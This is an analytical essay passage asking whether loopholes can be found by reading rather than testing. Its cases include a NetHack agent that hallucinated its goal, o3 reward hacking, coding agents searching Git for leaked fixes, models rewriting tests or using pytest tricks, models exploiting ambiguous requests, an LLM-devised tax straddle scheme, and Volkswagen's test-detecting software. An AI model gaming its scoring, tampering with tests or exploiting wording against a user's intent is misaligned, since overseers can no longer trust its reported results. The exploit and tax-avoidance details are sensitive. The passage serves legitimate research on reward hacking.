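More video has not automatically fixed this. Le, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found that the video-generating models of the time still often made objects float or accelerate wrongly. Developers had trained those models to produce convincing pictures, not to find the shortest law that explains them, so the failures are little evidence of what a better reasoner could learn from the same footage.

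### General laws and particular facts

Even if the webcam claim is true, it wouldn't help much with finding a loophole in one particular device. In the pinball exchange, Ruthenis granted that the laws of physics are much simpler than the details of a given table, and used this to argue that the laws should be easier to infer. Every falling object provides some evidence about gravity, while the evidence about one worn bumper is almost all inside the arcade.

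To predict what a system will do, a reasoner needs the laws that govern it, its current state, and enough computing power to calculate how that state changes. Someone in another LessWrong discussion said that the known laws of physics fit on a postcard, and asked what it could mean to need an experiment except to reduce the computing required. But those laws don't include the system's state, such as the nearby PCs and the open switch that Layzell's radio depended on.

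If a loophole depends on which of a million possible arrangements a room is in, the halving rule implies that 20 well-chosen yes-or-no answers are enough to identify the arrangement, since 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. A very good reasoner might therefore need little data. But all 20 answers have to come from that room or from something correlated with it, and a library of physics textbooks may not contain any of them.

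Institutions also have particulars that a general theory leaves out. One commenter argued that anyone with a good theory of consumer psychology could make money by picking products from a wholesale website and reselling them. Another, who had tried it, replied that the only way to learn whether a product will sell may be to buy some and offer it, and that whether ten times as many would sell is a separate question. A theory of what shoppers like doesn't cover how many want this item this month, or what other sellers are about to do. Similarly, a reader can find a gap in an expenses policy, but whether a claim that uses the gap will be questioned depends on the clerk who handles it.

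### Systems that people build to be predictable

Many of these details are nevertheless on record. People build most systems for others to use, so they make them behave consistently and document how they work. A manufacturer makes many copies of a pinball table from one set of drawings, so the ramps, targets and scores are the same on every copy and only the wear differs. A player who had never seen the table could study the drawings to look for a repeatable shot that scores well. The record is most complete for software, because the code a person reads can be the same code the machine runs.

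The records are more useful when products share parts. A weakness found in one product is likely to exist in others that contain the same component, and whoever found it may have published it. The searcher can then combine known facts about known parts. Thompson credits design restrictions with making circuits predictable. Those restrictions also help a stranger who wants to use the parts for something else, because a component that behaves the same way in every permitted setting will probably do so in a scheme its designer never considered.

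Gwern's *On Seeing Through and Unseeing* describes the habit of mind needed to work out loopholes in advance. A hacker ignores what a system is supposed to be and treats it as a collection of parts from which to build another system, usually with capabilities that nobody intended. The robot claw that fooled its judges by blocking the camera's view is a simple example. Its designers thought of the setup as a grasping task with people checking the grasp. Someone who saw it as a camera that flattened a scene into a picture, and people who scored the picture, would have had a fair chance of thinking of the trick.

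Reading a system's documents can reveal only some of its loopholes. Documents mostly describe what a system does when people use it as intended, while a loophole often depends on what it does otherwise. For example, the makers of Layzell's programmable switches had no reason to describe them as aerial inputs. If designers close the loopholes that are obvious from their own documents, those that remain will tend to depend on things the documents leave out, so a reader will be worse at predicting loopholes in a mature system than in a first draft.

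Some knowledge is never written down. Wang, in *How Technology Grows (a restatement of definite optimism)*, divides technology into tools, instructions and process knowledge, which people acquire by doing the work. Chipmakers have to know how to store wafers, how to enter a clean room, how much current to use at each stage and much else. Wang thinks this knowledge matters more than the tools or the patents, and doubts that someone with detailed instructions but no experience would get far. Exploiting a chip is easier than making one because it takes only one weakness, while a chipmaker needs every step to work. But if the weakness comes from how a factory handles its wafers, the published instructions may not reveal it.

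### Learning by thinking

Even when all the facts are available, someone has to notice what follows from them. Thinking can help with this, which is slightly puzzling because it adds no new evidence. *Learning Through Simulation* (Aronowitz and Lombrozo, 2020) explains how it can help, using a puzzle about two glasses. The glasses are equally tall and filled with water to the same level, but one is wider. If someone tips both at the same rate, which spills first?

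People often get this wrong, but if they close their eyes, hold out their hands as if gripping the glasses and imagine tipping them, they often correctly say that the wide one spills first. Geometry gives the same answer. A half-full glass starts to spill when the water's surface runs from the lip to the opposite corner of the base. This happens at the angle whose tangent is the glass's height divided by its width. A glass as wide as it is tall spills at 45 degrees, and one a quarter as wide as it is tall spills at about 76.

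People who imagined tipping the glasses didn't do this calculation, and usually couldn't say what their answer was based on. Aronowitz and Lombrozo think they had the relevant knowledge in a form that could guide their hands but that they couldn't put into words or use in an argument. Imagining the action produced an answer in a more usable form, a process Aronowitz and Lombrozo call representational extraction. A person can then imagine tipping fuller or emptier glasses to find out which features matter.

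Scientists do something similar with computers. In one example, physicists had two sets of measurements, one from Munich that fitted a theory of how certain atoms behave and one from Zurich that seemed to contradict it. Another group simulated the theory and found that it predicted the Zurich results too. The physicists already had the evidence, but it took the simulation to show that it supported the theory. A designer can miss a loophole in the same way, as happened with Layzell's radio, by knowing the relevant facts but never putting them together.

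Aronowitz and Lombrozo don't think imagined trials can replace real ones. They give the example of a golfer who always expects the ball to land further left than it does. Every imagined swing will contain the same error because it comes from the same faulty model, while a real swing will expose the error. Imagined swings are still useful because they show what the model predicts, which the golfer needs to know before comparing the prediction with the result.

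One experiment found a case in which imagining gave people no measurable help. In *Learning to Plan from Actual and Counterfactual Experiences* (2025), Yang and Gerstenberg asked participants to guide a character across an eight-by-three grid of desert tiles. Safe tiles were always sand. Unsafe ones turned to quicksand 80 percent of the time and slowed the character down. Participants chose a whole route and then watched the character walk it, which revealed the state of the tiles it stepped on. Seeing quicksand once proved that a tile was unsafe. Seeing sand was weaker evidence, because a tile that had started at even odds still had a one-in-six chance of being unsafe. The start, the goal and some roadblocks moved between trials, so memorizing one route wasn't enough.

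In the first study, 60 people in three equal groups each crossed four deserts 15 times. The first group did nothing else. After every crossing, the second group planned a better route for the day they had just seen, and the third planned a route from a new starting point for an imaginary new day. Neither group learned how the imagined routes would have turned out. All three groups improved with experience, and there was no reliable difference between them.

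The second study had 98 people in two groups and dropped the imaginary new day. At the end of each desert, participants marked every tile as safe or unsafe. Those who had imagined better routes marked, on average, about a quarter of a tile more correctly, out of 24, than the other group, with a 95 percent credible interval from one tile fewer to one and a half more. Their imagined routes contained fewer unsafe tiles than the routes they had walked, which shows that they took the exercise seriously.

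Yang and Gerstenberg suggest several explanations. The extra thinking may have taken as much effort as it saved, or people in the other group may have been imagining alternatives anyway. The task may also have been too simple for imagining alternatives to help, since once people knew which tiles were dangerous they only had to walk round them. The studies compared experience plus imagining with experience alone, so they don't show how people would do with imagining in place of experience. The unknown part of the problem was also something people could learn only by stepping on a tile. Chess players who go over a lost game at home, by contrast, know exactly how every piece moves, so they can work out what a different move would have allowed.

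## Loopholes in software that an AI system can read

Someone who reads a program's source code is in much the same position as the chess player going over a lost game. The code contains every rule, and a patient reader can follow it to see what any move would lead to. If prediction can replace testing anywhere, it should be here. But a reader can miss a rule that is in plain view, and large programs have a great many rules. (Trained AI judges are a different matter, because nobody has written out their criteria.)

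### The agent that hallucinated its goal

NetHack is a dungeon game from 1987 that shows monsters and objects as letters and symbols. *The NetHack Learning Environment* (2020), which made the game available for AI research, includes a task that rewards the agent for reaching a character called the Oracle. The Oracle is usually between the fifth and ninth levels of the dungeon, so the agent has to find a series of staircases and often search whole levels on the way.

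Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Motif*, trained an agent on this task with help from a language model, Llama 2. NetHack prints short messages about events in the game, such as a door opening. The researchers showed Llama 2 pairs of these messages, asked which one was the better sign of progress, and trained a small network to turn the answers into a numerical reward. The agent then learned from the sum

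total reward = 0.1 × message reward + 10 × task reward,

where the task reward was 50 for reaching the Oracle and nothing otherwise. The message reward shrank quickly when the same message came up again, so the agent couldn't live off one door.

The agent succeeded in about 30 percent of episodes, on a task where nobody had reported real progress without human demonstrations. (Dharna and colleagues give 40 percent in their retelling.) When the researchers watched it play, they saw that it almost never left the first level. It survived there for thousands of turns until it met a monster called a yellow mold, which it killed and ate. Eating the mold made it hallucinate, and a hallucinating player sees each monster as some other monster. The agent then waited next to a monster, without attacking it, until the monster happened to look like the Oracle and the environment recorded a success.

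### What the documents would have told a reader

D'Oro's LessWrong post *wireheading and misalignment by composition on nethack* describes a loophole that starts in the reward code. The code counts the task as solved if the Oracle's symbol is in a cell near the agent's own symbol. It checks what the screen shows, so a suspicious reader would ask what else could make the Oracle's symbol appear there.

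According to NetHack Wiki's *Hallucination*, monsters seem to cycle through various appearances while the player hallucinates. The exact rule is one line in NetHack's *display.h*, the file that sets out how the game draws things. If the player is hallucinating, the game picks a monster at random from the complete list, and otherwise it uses the real one. Each kind of monster has its own display number, and a randomly picked monster gets the same number as a real monster of that kind. A program that checks the screen for the Oracle therefore can't tell a hallucinated Oracle from a real one.

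Next, the agent needs a way to hallucinate. NetHack Wiki's *Yellow mold* describes yellow molds as quite rare but weak, and says that eating a yellow mold's corpse always causes hallucination. The effect lasts 200 turns. A potion of hallucination works for longer, but the agent would have to find one.

It remains to work out the odds. NetHack has about 385 kinds of monster, so each time the game redraws a neighbouring monster there is about a 1 in 385 chance that it looks like the Oracle. After *n* redraws the chance of at least one success is

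1 − (1 − 1/385)ⁿ.

This comes to 30 percent after 137 redraws and about 41 percent after 200. A commenter on D'Oro's post did this calculation correctly but doubted the whole story, because a beginner's character would not survive 137 turns beside a hostile monster. One of the researchers replied that the agent had avoided the danger by pressing Enter, which makes the game redraw the monster without letting any game time pass, so the monster never gets a turn. The agent can therefore keep pressing Enter, and a thousand presses give a 93 percent chance.

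The commenter knew NetHack very well and had just read that the trick worked, but still calculated that it shouldn't. The public wiki mentions the fact the commenter was missing: appearances change at every screen update, even if the player only starts an action and then cancels it. The commenter also wondered whether the check tested only for the "@" sign, which the Oracle shares with about 80 other monsters. If so, the easiest method would be to stand next to a shopkeeper on the second or third level. This guess was sensible but wrong, because the check was specific to the Oracle.

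A reader of *display.h* could propose a safer version of the trick. While the player hallucinates, the code also draws statues as random monsters, using the display numbers of live ones. A statue can't attack, so the agent could wait beside it for all 200 turns without needing the Enter key. A pet would also be safe to wait beside, but the game has separate display numbers for pets, so a check for the ordinary Oracle would probably miss a pet that looks like the Oracle. Someone would have to run this to find out whether the environment accepts the trick and whether the agent can find a statue near the start. The idea is also much easier to think of once someone has mentioned hallucination.

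The display code and the reward check each look reasonable alone. The game is supposed to mislead a hallucinating player, and the check would work for a player who wasn't hallucinating. Dharna and colleagues describe a similar case in StarCraft II, a strategy game in which researchers were training agents to command small armies. The rewards went up, but the agents had learned to run out of the area in which the researchers' software controlled them. Control then passed to the game's built-in opponent program, which fought competently. To predict this, a reader would have had to consider the two programs together and ask what happens when control passes from one to the other.

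Documentation would have been less useful in another of these cases, in which an OpenAI agent played Minecraft. If a player clicks an item in the recipe book and closes the inventory at the right moment, the item appears in the inventory even though nobody has crafted it. The player can't use it, but the reward function counted it as obtained. Because a manual describes how crafting is meant to work, a reader would have needed the game's code, and a lot of time, to find this glitch.

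### Predictions made after the fact

The agent found the NetHack loophole through reinforcement learning, not by reading the software. Llama 2 only compared messages, and a commenter under D'Oro's post who had talked to one of the researchers said that the model hadn't suggested the trick. The message reward helped by making the agent good enough at the game to survive for thousands of turns on the first level. Klissarov and colleagues report that an agent trained on the task reward alone never discovered the trick. Dharna and colleagues report that earlier algorithms missed it too, presumably because they seldom reached the rarer parts of the game.

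Even with the message reward, finding the loophole depended on luck. When the researchers reworded their instructions to Llama 2, keeping nearly the same meaning, the resulting agent went down the dungeon and looked for the Oracle properly. This change would have been hard to predict from any document. The researchers also closed the loophole by counting a success only if the agent was not hallucinating. Their method still solved the task, though less often.

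The chain of inference in the last few paragraphs is short because it starts from the answer. A reader who began with only the reward code and the wiki would have had to consider blindness, telepathy, shape-changing, shopkeepers and much else, and most of these would have led nowhere. A finished explanation leaves out the ideas that failed. This hindsight problem makes almost any software loophole look predictable, because once someone has found the relevant lines of code, they can usually construct a tidy argument from them to the exploit.

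A loophole should count as predicted only if someone recorded the prediction before the run, and the record must also include the predictions that failed. Otherwise, a person who lists a hundred vague worries gets credit for the one that came true. Rajan's experiment with software patches met this standard because all the language model's proposals, good and bad, were fixed before the tests ran.

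No such record exists for the NetHack case, though language models probably knew the relevant facts. *BALROG* (2024), a set of tests in which language models play games, found that they know a lot about NetHack. It asked them, for example, about eating rotten food, which can cause hallucination, and scored separately whether a model knew the fact, drew the right conclusion, and acted on it while playing. Finding a loophole also requires connecting the fact to a line of somebody else's reward code. A fair trial would give a model the code and documentation, ask it for a ranked list of exploits, and then run all of them.

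### Coding agents that can see how they are scored

Much of the recent evidence comes from AI agents that write software. The code that scores their work is often only a page or two long, and they read it in seconds, so they ought to be the best candidates for finding loopholes by reading alone.

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) compares two sets of tasks that differed in how much of the scoring the model could see. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's o3 before its release. On HCAST, a broad collection of mostly software tasks, it found reward hacking in 0.7 percent of runs, but warned that it might have missed some. On RE-Bench, a set of problems in AI research engineering, it found reward hacking in about 30 percent of runs, more than 43 times the HCAST rate. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually reward hacked in every run.

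METR suggests that the difference may come from RE-Bench showing the model its entire scoring function. A visible function is easier to get round, and seeing it may also prompt the model to try. But METR points out that the RE-Bench tasks may have been harder, and a model that can't solve a task honestly has more reason to use a loophole. METR also notes that it ran those tasks with different scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and instructions. Isolating the effect of visibility would require running the same tasks with the scoring function visible and with it hidden. The agents could also execute code during these tasks, so the 43-fold gap doesn't measure what they found by reading alone.

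All such rates are also hard to interpret because they depend on what a model is willing to do as well as on what it can find. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), includes a comparison of reward hacking rates under different instructions. The rate was 80 percent with the original instructions and stayed there when a request not to cheat was added. It fell to 70 percent with a request not to reward hack, but was 95 percent when the instructions asked for only the methods that the task's designer probably intended. o3's low rate on HCAST might mean that it rarely noticed loopholes, or that it noticed them but didn't need them.

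### Searching for an answer that someone left behind

*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) came closer to testing reading alone. Gui ran nine coding models three times on each of 20 difficult tasks from three large open-source projects, including the Linux kernel. The agents could read and search files but not change them, and they had no network connection.

The loophole comes from the way people build such tasks. They copy a project from a public repository and return it to its state before somebody fixed a certain bug, and the agent has to write the fix again. But Git, the program that stores the project's history, doesn't delete later versions when someone goes back to an earlier one. Unless the builder carefully removes the original fix, it stays in that history, where the agent can look it up. This follows from Git's documented behaviour, so a reader who knows how the tasks are built could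 predict the loophole without testing anything.

Nearly every model searched for a newer copy of the code or the hidden tests, although Gui had carefully removed them. The models usually made an honest attempt first and began searching when it stalled, mostly on the hardest tasks. They started by looking for later versions on other branches. When that failed, some searched Git's raw storage for versions that no branch pointed to, and then the rest of the disk.

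Each search rested on a guess that the fix might still be there, and the log recorded the search before the result came back. The guesses therefore count as predictions by the standard for hindsight, though all of them were wrong in Gui's sandbox. They were still reasonable, because the US standards agency NIST describes agents that found later code this way on SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark built from real bugs.

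Gui argues that the models learned to make these searches during training, in environments where the answer really had leaked, and doesn't regard the searches as a sign of intelligence. If Gui is right, the models found the loophole through testing and then reused it in a new place. Gui observes that different models use similar sequences of commands, which fits the idea of a shared habit. But Git has only so many places where a lost version could be, and anyone who reasoned it out would probably check them in much the same order. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers could examine what the models encountered in training, or hide the answer somewhere that no leaky environment ever had.

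A model may have been trained on the later version of Linux and may reproduce the fix from memory. Gui deliberately excludes this route and counts it as honest work, because the knowledge was in the model before the run began. The case doesn't fit neatly into a comparison of prediction and testing, since the model needs neither to reproduce the fix.

### First attempts and repeated feedback

If reading the code were enough, a model that could see a loophole should use it on the first attempt, and feedback would add little. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) provides a very simple setting for testing this. The model has to combine given numbers with ordinary arithmetic to reach a target. It receives two short files, one with the problem and a blank for the answer, and one with the test that checks the answer. It can rewrite both, so it can either solve the problem or change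 the test so that any answer passes. *Countdown-Code* counts a reward hack whenever the test passes but the arithmetic is wrong.

They trained eight small open models by reinforcement learning, with five passes over 4,000 of these problems. Only two learned to hack. The other six could read the test file and had thousands of scored attempts, but they got better at arithmetic instead. So a model that can read the evaluator's code won't necessarily exploit it, even with a great deal of feedback.

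The results changed when the researchers trained the models on worked examples from a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini, before starting reinforcement learning. They kept the 15,599 examples that passed the test, as developers commonly do, and about 1.2 percent of those, fewer than 200, were hacks. After this training, the models still hacked at a rate of nearly zero. But within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, several that previously had not learned to hack began using the loophole. Llama-3.1-8B never used it, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was hacking on 96 percent of problems by the end.

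The examples also affected which trick a model used. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had seen o4-mini's hacks, almost always rewrote the test. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one of the two models that had discovered hacking on their own by trial and error, left the test alone and changed the target number to one it could reach.

The hacks by o4-mini, though fewer than 200, are perhaps better evidence that a model can find loopholes by reading. Khalifa and colleagues had not trained it on the task, and when it couldn't find a solution, it sometimes rewrote the test or made it return "true" every time. Although this loophole is very easy to find, the result suggests that a stronger model can go from a test file to a working exploit without the prolonged feedback that the small models needed. The 1.2 percent figure doesn't measure how often o4-mini noticed the loophole, because the model apparently had little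 reason to cheat on arithmetic problems it could solve.

### Learning from another agent's test

An agent can also avoid testing by copying an agent that has already tested. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, studied this with programming problems scored by pytest, a common tool for running Python tests. They focused on three known tricks. A program can end the test run early with a signal that means success, return an object made to equal any expected answer, or include a configuration file that makes pytest report failures as passes. The researchers confirmed a hack only if the code contained one of these tricks, passed under pytest, and failed under a stricter evaluator unaffected by pytest's weaknesses.

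The researchers first produced agents with a habit of hacking the tests. They trained small open models on documents about how the testing environment worked, then trained them for 500 steps by reinforcement learning against the leaky tests. The instructions in the second stage never mentioned hacking. The models began to hack regularly only after scored attempts, since reading the documents was not enough.

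Two of these agents then served as teammates for agents without the training, which saw a few of the teammate's passing programs for other problems before writing their own. With the configuration-file trick, confirmed hacks made up 52 percent of Claude Opus 4.7's submissions after it saw three such programs and 85 percent after it saw ten. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 69 to 77 percent, while Claude Opus 5 stayed between 15 and 17 percent and GPT-5.5 stayed below 1 percent. The trick of ending the test run early spread much less, and Claude Opus 4.7 never exceeded 19 percent with it. Hu and colleagues think this is because a configuration file looks like a useful part of the test setup, while a bare command to exit has no obvious connection with the problem.

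The newcomer is observing passively. It has run nothing itself, but it can see a program that someone else ran and that passed. It may not have learned anything new from this, because a leading model very likely knows what a pytest configuration file can do. The teammate's example may have served more as permission than as information. Hu and colleagues similarly note that a model that rarely uses the trick may be unable to use it or may be declining to.

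The researchers also tested whether hacking would continue among agents that never saw the trained teammate's work. They arranged agents in chains, and only the first agent saw that work. Each later agent saw passing programs by the agent before it, then wrote its own. Across the full set of problems, honest solutions generally diluted the hacks. On hard problems, which a model solved honestly no more than half the time on its own, hacking persisted in several chains. Among Gemini 3.1 Pro agents, ending the test run early became more common along the chain, and the programs included more frequent and more persuasive justifications for it. Hacks also spread through plain-language plans, which the trained agents wrote and untrained agents turned into code.

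Every program handed down these chains had passed the leaky tests, so each agent could learn from a test that it hadn't run. If one agent in a large group finds a loophole by trial and error, the others can learn it without repeating the trials, so the group needs very few tests per agent.

### Forecasting when training will find the loophole

Developers often know that a training environment has loopholes but can't close them all. They may want to know how long they can train before the model starts to rely on one. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) try to predict this before the training run. They define the onset of reward hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the model's attempts are hacks.

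Deng and colleagues found that a model often doesn't reach this point sooner if it already hacks now and then. The onset depends on the order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of attempts per problem, and it varies by chance between runs with identical settings.

SimHack ignores the model's internal workings and keeps only three probabilities for each training problem, which are the chances that an attempt will be correct, a hack, or something else. At each step it draws some imaginary attempts from these probabilities and then updates them. In simplified form, the rule is

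*S*ₜ₊₁ ∝ α(*B*ₜ) × *S*ₜ + β(*B*ₜ),

where *S* holds the probabilities and *B* is the batch of imaginary attempts. The factor α strengthens or weakens tendencies the model already has, and β adds new ones. Both depend on the whole batch, so a successful hack on one problem can make hacking more likely on the others. Suppose the probabilities for one problem are 0.6 correct, 0.1 hack and 0.3 other, and a batch doubles the weight on hacking and changes nothing else. The weights become 0.6, 0.2 and 0.3, which add up to 1.1, so the chance of a hack rises from 10 to about 18 percent. After a few more such steps it passes a half.

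The researchers estimated α and β from ten real training runs of a small, 0.6-billion-parameter model. They then forecast the onset of hacking for eight new training set-ups with a 4-billion-parameter model, and compared the forecasts with ten real runs of each. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3 percent on average. The correlation between the predicted and actual order of the set-ups was 0.85.

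For comparison, the researchers also used five real runs of each set-up to predict the other five. This did worse than the simulation, with an error of 23.5 percent and a correlation of 0.67. Onset times vary a good deal between runs, so five is a small sample, and SimHack could simulate each set-up a hundred times using almost no resources. The researchers used SimHack to choose between different orders for the same problems, then confirmed that real training with the chosen orders ran 96.6 percent longer before hacking took over. Going from easy problems to hard ones made hacking worse.

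SimHack supports the weak claim for prediction quite well, since ten runs that took little compute replaced many that would have taken much more. It still needs those ten runs and some sample attempts from the larger model before that model is trained. Building and checking the method took 325 training runs, which used about 9,000 hours of processor time. The researchers chose the two loopholes themselves and wrote detectors for them, so if a model found a third that passed the tests, SimHack would probably record it as a correct answer.

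## Loopholes in written rules, measurements and human or AI judges

An agent that has read its scoring program can in principle work out what will pass, because the program will do what its code specifies. People can read tax law too, but an official or a court has to apply it, and may not interpret a sentence the way the taxpayer hopes. The published wording doesn't show how officials have come to understand it, how often they check, or how far they will tolerate a reading that fits the words but obviously defeats the rule's purpose. Someone looking for a loophole in a written rule therefore has to find a second meaning and then judge whether an official or court will accept it.

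### Finding a second meaning

Language models can find second meanings without trial and error. *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) gave models a goal and an instruction to comply with the user, then sent them an ambiguous request that conflicted with the goal. In one version, the model had objects, such as gold rings, and had to keep as many as it could. The user then asked for "some" of them. People who ask for some rings normally want more than one, but a model that hands over a single ring can claim to have complied.

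Llama-3.1-70B gave exactly one object in 318 of 480 trials, and Gemini 2.0 Flash gave only one even when it had 10,000. When the researchers asked separately whether the user wanted one object or more than one, both models answered correctly every time, so they had understood the request. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered that question just as well but generally gave more than one object. It may have missed the loophole or declined to use it.

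Another version used rules of the form "A and B or C", with no comma. Suppose a client pays 30 percent tax if they "live in Texas and are married or have donated to charity", and 10 percent otherwise. An unmarried donor in New York owes 30 percent if the rule means (A and B) or C, but 10 percent if it means A and (B or C). Choi and colleagues also ran each case with the two rates swapped. A model that always read such sentences the same way would gain in one case and lose in the other, so it could gain overall only by changing its reading to suit the rates. The larger models did this to some extent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did it most, but still fell far short of the best possible result. In a card game with a rule of the same form, Claude 3.7 Sonnet first worked out that its card earned 10 points, then looked for another valid reading and claimed 90.

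The card game is better evidence than the tax cases, where several of the strongest models judged that the government would prefer the client to pay less. Some cited the Laffer curve, the idea that high tax rates can reduce revenue. Those models may not have detected any conflict between the lower rate and the purpose of the law.

All these models found the gaps by reading, but nobody responded to their answers. A real user who received one ring could ask for more. The researchers also tested the models on 36 short stories from earlier research on people. In one, a worker who is told to put "some paper" in the printer can add a single sheet. The person asking was a boss, a colleague or a subordinate. In the earlier research, this affected how willing people were to use a loophole, presumably because a boss can make trouble for them afterwards. It made no consistent difference to the models.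 They had nothing to lose in a story, but the result suggests that their choices depended more on the wording of the request than on who would judge the response.

### Tax schemes on paper

Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025), in *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, tested language models on 36 known American schemes for reducing tax. Most of the schemes came from a public list kept by the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax agency. Public descriptions leave out details that a taxpayer would need, so an expert in tax law spent at least nine hours on each scheme, reconstructing and checking its steps. The researchers excluded schemes that depend on disputed valuations of assets, since those don't rest on the wording of the law. The work is a step towards Shelter Check, a proposed AI system. According to *OpenAI Cribbed Our Tax Example, But Can GPT-4 Really Do Tax?* (2023), Shelter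 Check would let the tax authorities, Congress and the courts find such schemes before accountants and lawyers do.

They asked whether each scheme was "viable" and whether it was "correct", a distinction close to the one between wording and application. A scheme is viable if the legal texts give it a reasonable basis, which may protect the taxpayer from penalties. It is correct if it achieves its goal under the law. Many schemes in use are viable but would fail in court. The taxpayers who use them hope not to be audited, and can save money for years if they aren't.

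In the hardest task, the researchers gave two models from 2024 the relevant legal texts and the taxpayer's circumstances and goals, and asked for a complete scheme. An expert gave full marks if the scheme worked under those texts, met the goals and made commercial sense. OpenAI's o1-preview got full marks on 11 of the 36 schemes and Claude 3.5 on 7. Current models would presumably do better.

One of o1-preview's schemes appears to be new, as the researchers searched court decisions and IRS documents and found no earlier version. The taxpayer becomes the largest participant in a common trust fund, a type of pooled investment. The fund buys a straddle, a pair of contracts in which one gains what the other loses. It first disposes of the losing contract and passes the loss to the participants in proportion to their shares. The other participants then put in more money, which shrinks the taxpayer's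 share, and later in the same tax year the fund disposes of the winning contract. If each contract moves by $100 and the taxpayer's share falls from 90 to 10 percent, the taxpayer reports a $90 loss and a $10 gain, for a net loss of $80, even though the straddle as a whole broke even. Disposing of both contracts in one tax year avoids the restrictions that Congress has placed on straddles.

This is good evidence that a model can propose a loophole by reading, but o1-preview was given the laws that a known scheme relied on and told to use them, which removed most of the search through hundreds of thousands of pages. The expert's full marks are also still a prediction about what the IRS and the courts would do. American courts can disregard a transaction that has no real purpose apart from saving tax, even if the text of the law permits every step.

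The models were worse at recognising schemes that fail. Blair-Stanek and colleagues changed one step in each of the 36 schemes so that the scheme definitely would not work, but OpenAI's o3 still accepted 12 and Claude 4 accepted 20. In earlier drafts of this test, models had invented facts that would let a scheme succeed, and the researchers had to rule those facts out explicitly. When models graded the schemes that o1-preview and Claude 3.5 had written, their marks agreed poorly with an expert's. Claude 4 never gave a zero and marked half the schemes too generously. A system built from these models would produce many candidates and leave most of the checking to expensive lawyers.

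A computer can do some of that checking if the law is translated into code. Fratrič, Holzenberger and Amariles (2025), in *Can AI expose tax loopholes?*, built a prototype in which simulated taxpayers try sequences of actions under coded tax rules, and it flags unusually profitable sequences as possible loopholes. These software runs can prove that a scheme satisfies the rules as coded. But the translation takes a lot of work, and the translator must choose one meaning for each ambiguous sentence, which may remove the ambiguity a scheme needs.

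The IRS list and published court cases record some of what a tax rule's wording leaves out. They show how officials reacted to earlier schemes, so a reader can learn from them without testing anything. General knowledge also suggests that a long tax code has gaps. It is much harder to know whether a particular new scheme will survive, and trying it on a tax return is a slow test that may alert the agency.

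### Volkswagen and the published test

Volkswagen's diesel cars exploited a gap in how regulators measured emissions, rather than a loophole in the law. US law already banned "defeat devices", which bypass or weaken a car's emission controls. Regulators checked compliance by running a car through a fixed pattern of speeds on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stays still.

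The driving pattern was public, and anyone can read the city version in eCFR's *Appendix I to Part 86*, part of the online edition of US federal regulations. The accompanying rule, eCFR's *EPA dynamometer driving schedules*, defines each pattern as a smooth curve of speed over time, with its own non-repeating series of idling, accelerating, cruising and slowing down. By January 2009, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) also offered the patterns as files on its web page *Dynamometer Driver's Aid*, including the main federal test at one and ten readings per second.

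An engineer could have worked out from these documents alone how a car might cheat the test. Drivers rarely follow the published speed trace exactly, so a car's computer could detect a test by comparing its recent speeds with the trace. It could then run the emission controls fully during the test and cut them back afterwards.

The Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* uses court documents to describe how Volkswagen cheated on US emissions tests. In 2006, the company's engineers began designing a diesel engine to meet stricter US limits on nitrogen oxides (NOx), a group of harmful exhaust gases. They came to believe that they couldn't meet the limits with a car that enough Americans would buy, so they wrote software that recognised the "standard published drive cycles" used in the tests. The software switched the car to a different mode on the road,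 where it emitted up to 40 times the permitted NOx. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 of these cars in the United States.

Getting the cheating software to work took engineering on real vehicles. According to the Justice Department's *United States v. Volkswagen*, the engineering firm IAV worked with a co-conspirator to design, test and implement it. Around 2012, hardware in some of the cars began to fail, and Volkswagen's engineers suspected that running in test mode was overstressing the exhaust system. In 2014 they changed the software so that a car started in road mode and switched to test mode only when it detected a test. They also made the software check the steering wheel's angle, and installed the new version in existing cars as an update.

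Someone at a desk could have thought of using the steering wheel to detect a test, because the driver of a car on rollers has little reason to steer. The hardware failures would have been much harder to foresee, and they appeared only after the cars had been on sale for several years. Unlike a taxpayer with a new scheme, Volkswagen could rehearse the official test in its own laboratory as often as it liked before a regulator saw the car, because the test was published in full.

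Outsiders discovered the problem by measuring cars on the road. Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, fitted three diesel cars with portable instruments and drove them over five motorway, city and hill routes in California. One car exceeded the NOx standard by a factor of 15 to 35 and another by 5 to 20. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) confirms that both were Volkswagens. On the official cycle in a California state laboratory, the same two cars were within the limit of about 0.043 grams of NOx per kilometre, emitting 0.022 and 0.016 grams.

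The researchers had checked beforehand that none of the cars reported a fault. Cold engines couldn't explain the difference either, since the road tests began with warm engines and the laboratory cycle includes a cold start. But the measurements did not identify the cause. The third car generally met the standard but exceeded it about tenfold on hilly routes, so a high reading on the road did not prove cheating. One of the Volkswagens met the standard on flat stretches of motorway with the cruise control on, so a short road test there could have missed the problem.

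Regulators then spent about 18 months questioning Volkswagen and testing cars themselves, while the company supplied data meant to suggest innocent technical faults. The California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* records that Volkswagen admitted in September 2015 that it had used defeat devices, after the agencies demanded an explanation. The EPA announced later that month that it would add screening for defeat devices to its compliance checks, according to its *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

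The Volkswagen case gives each view of loopholes some support. Anyone reading the regulations could have seen that manufacturers were able to cheat, which would have been a good reason to start screening years earlier, but not which manufacturers were cheating or by how much. Someone with Volkswagen's engine software might have found that out without a road test, but the company concealed what the software did, so outsiders had to infer it from exhaust measurements.

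### A claw in front of a camera

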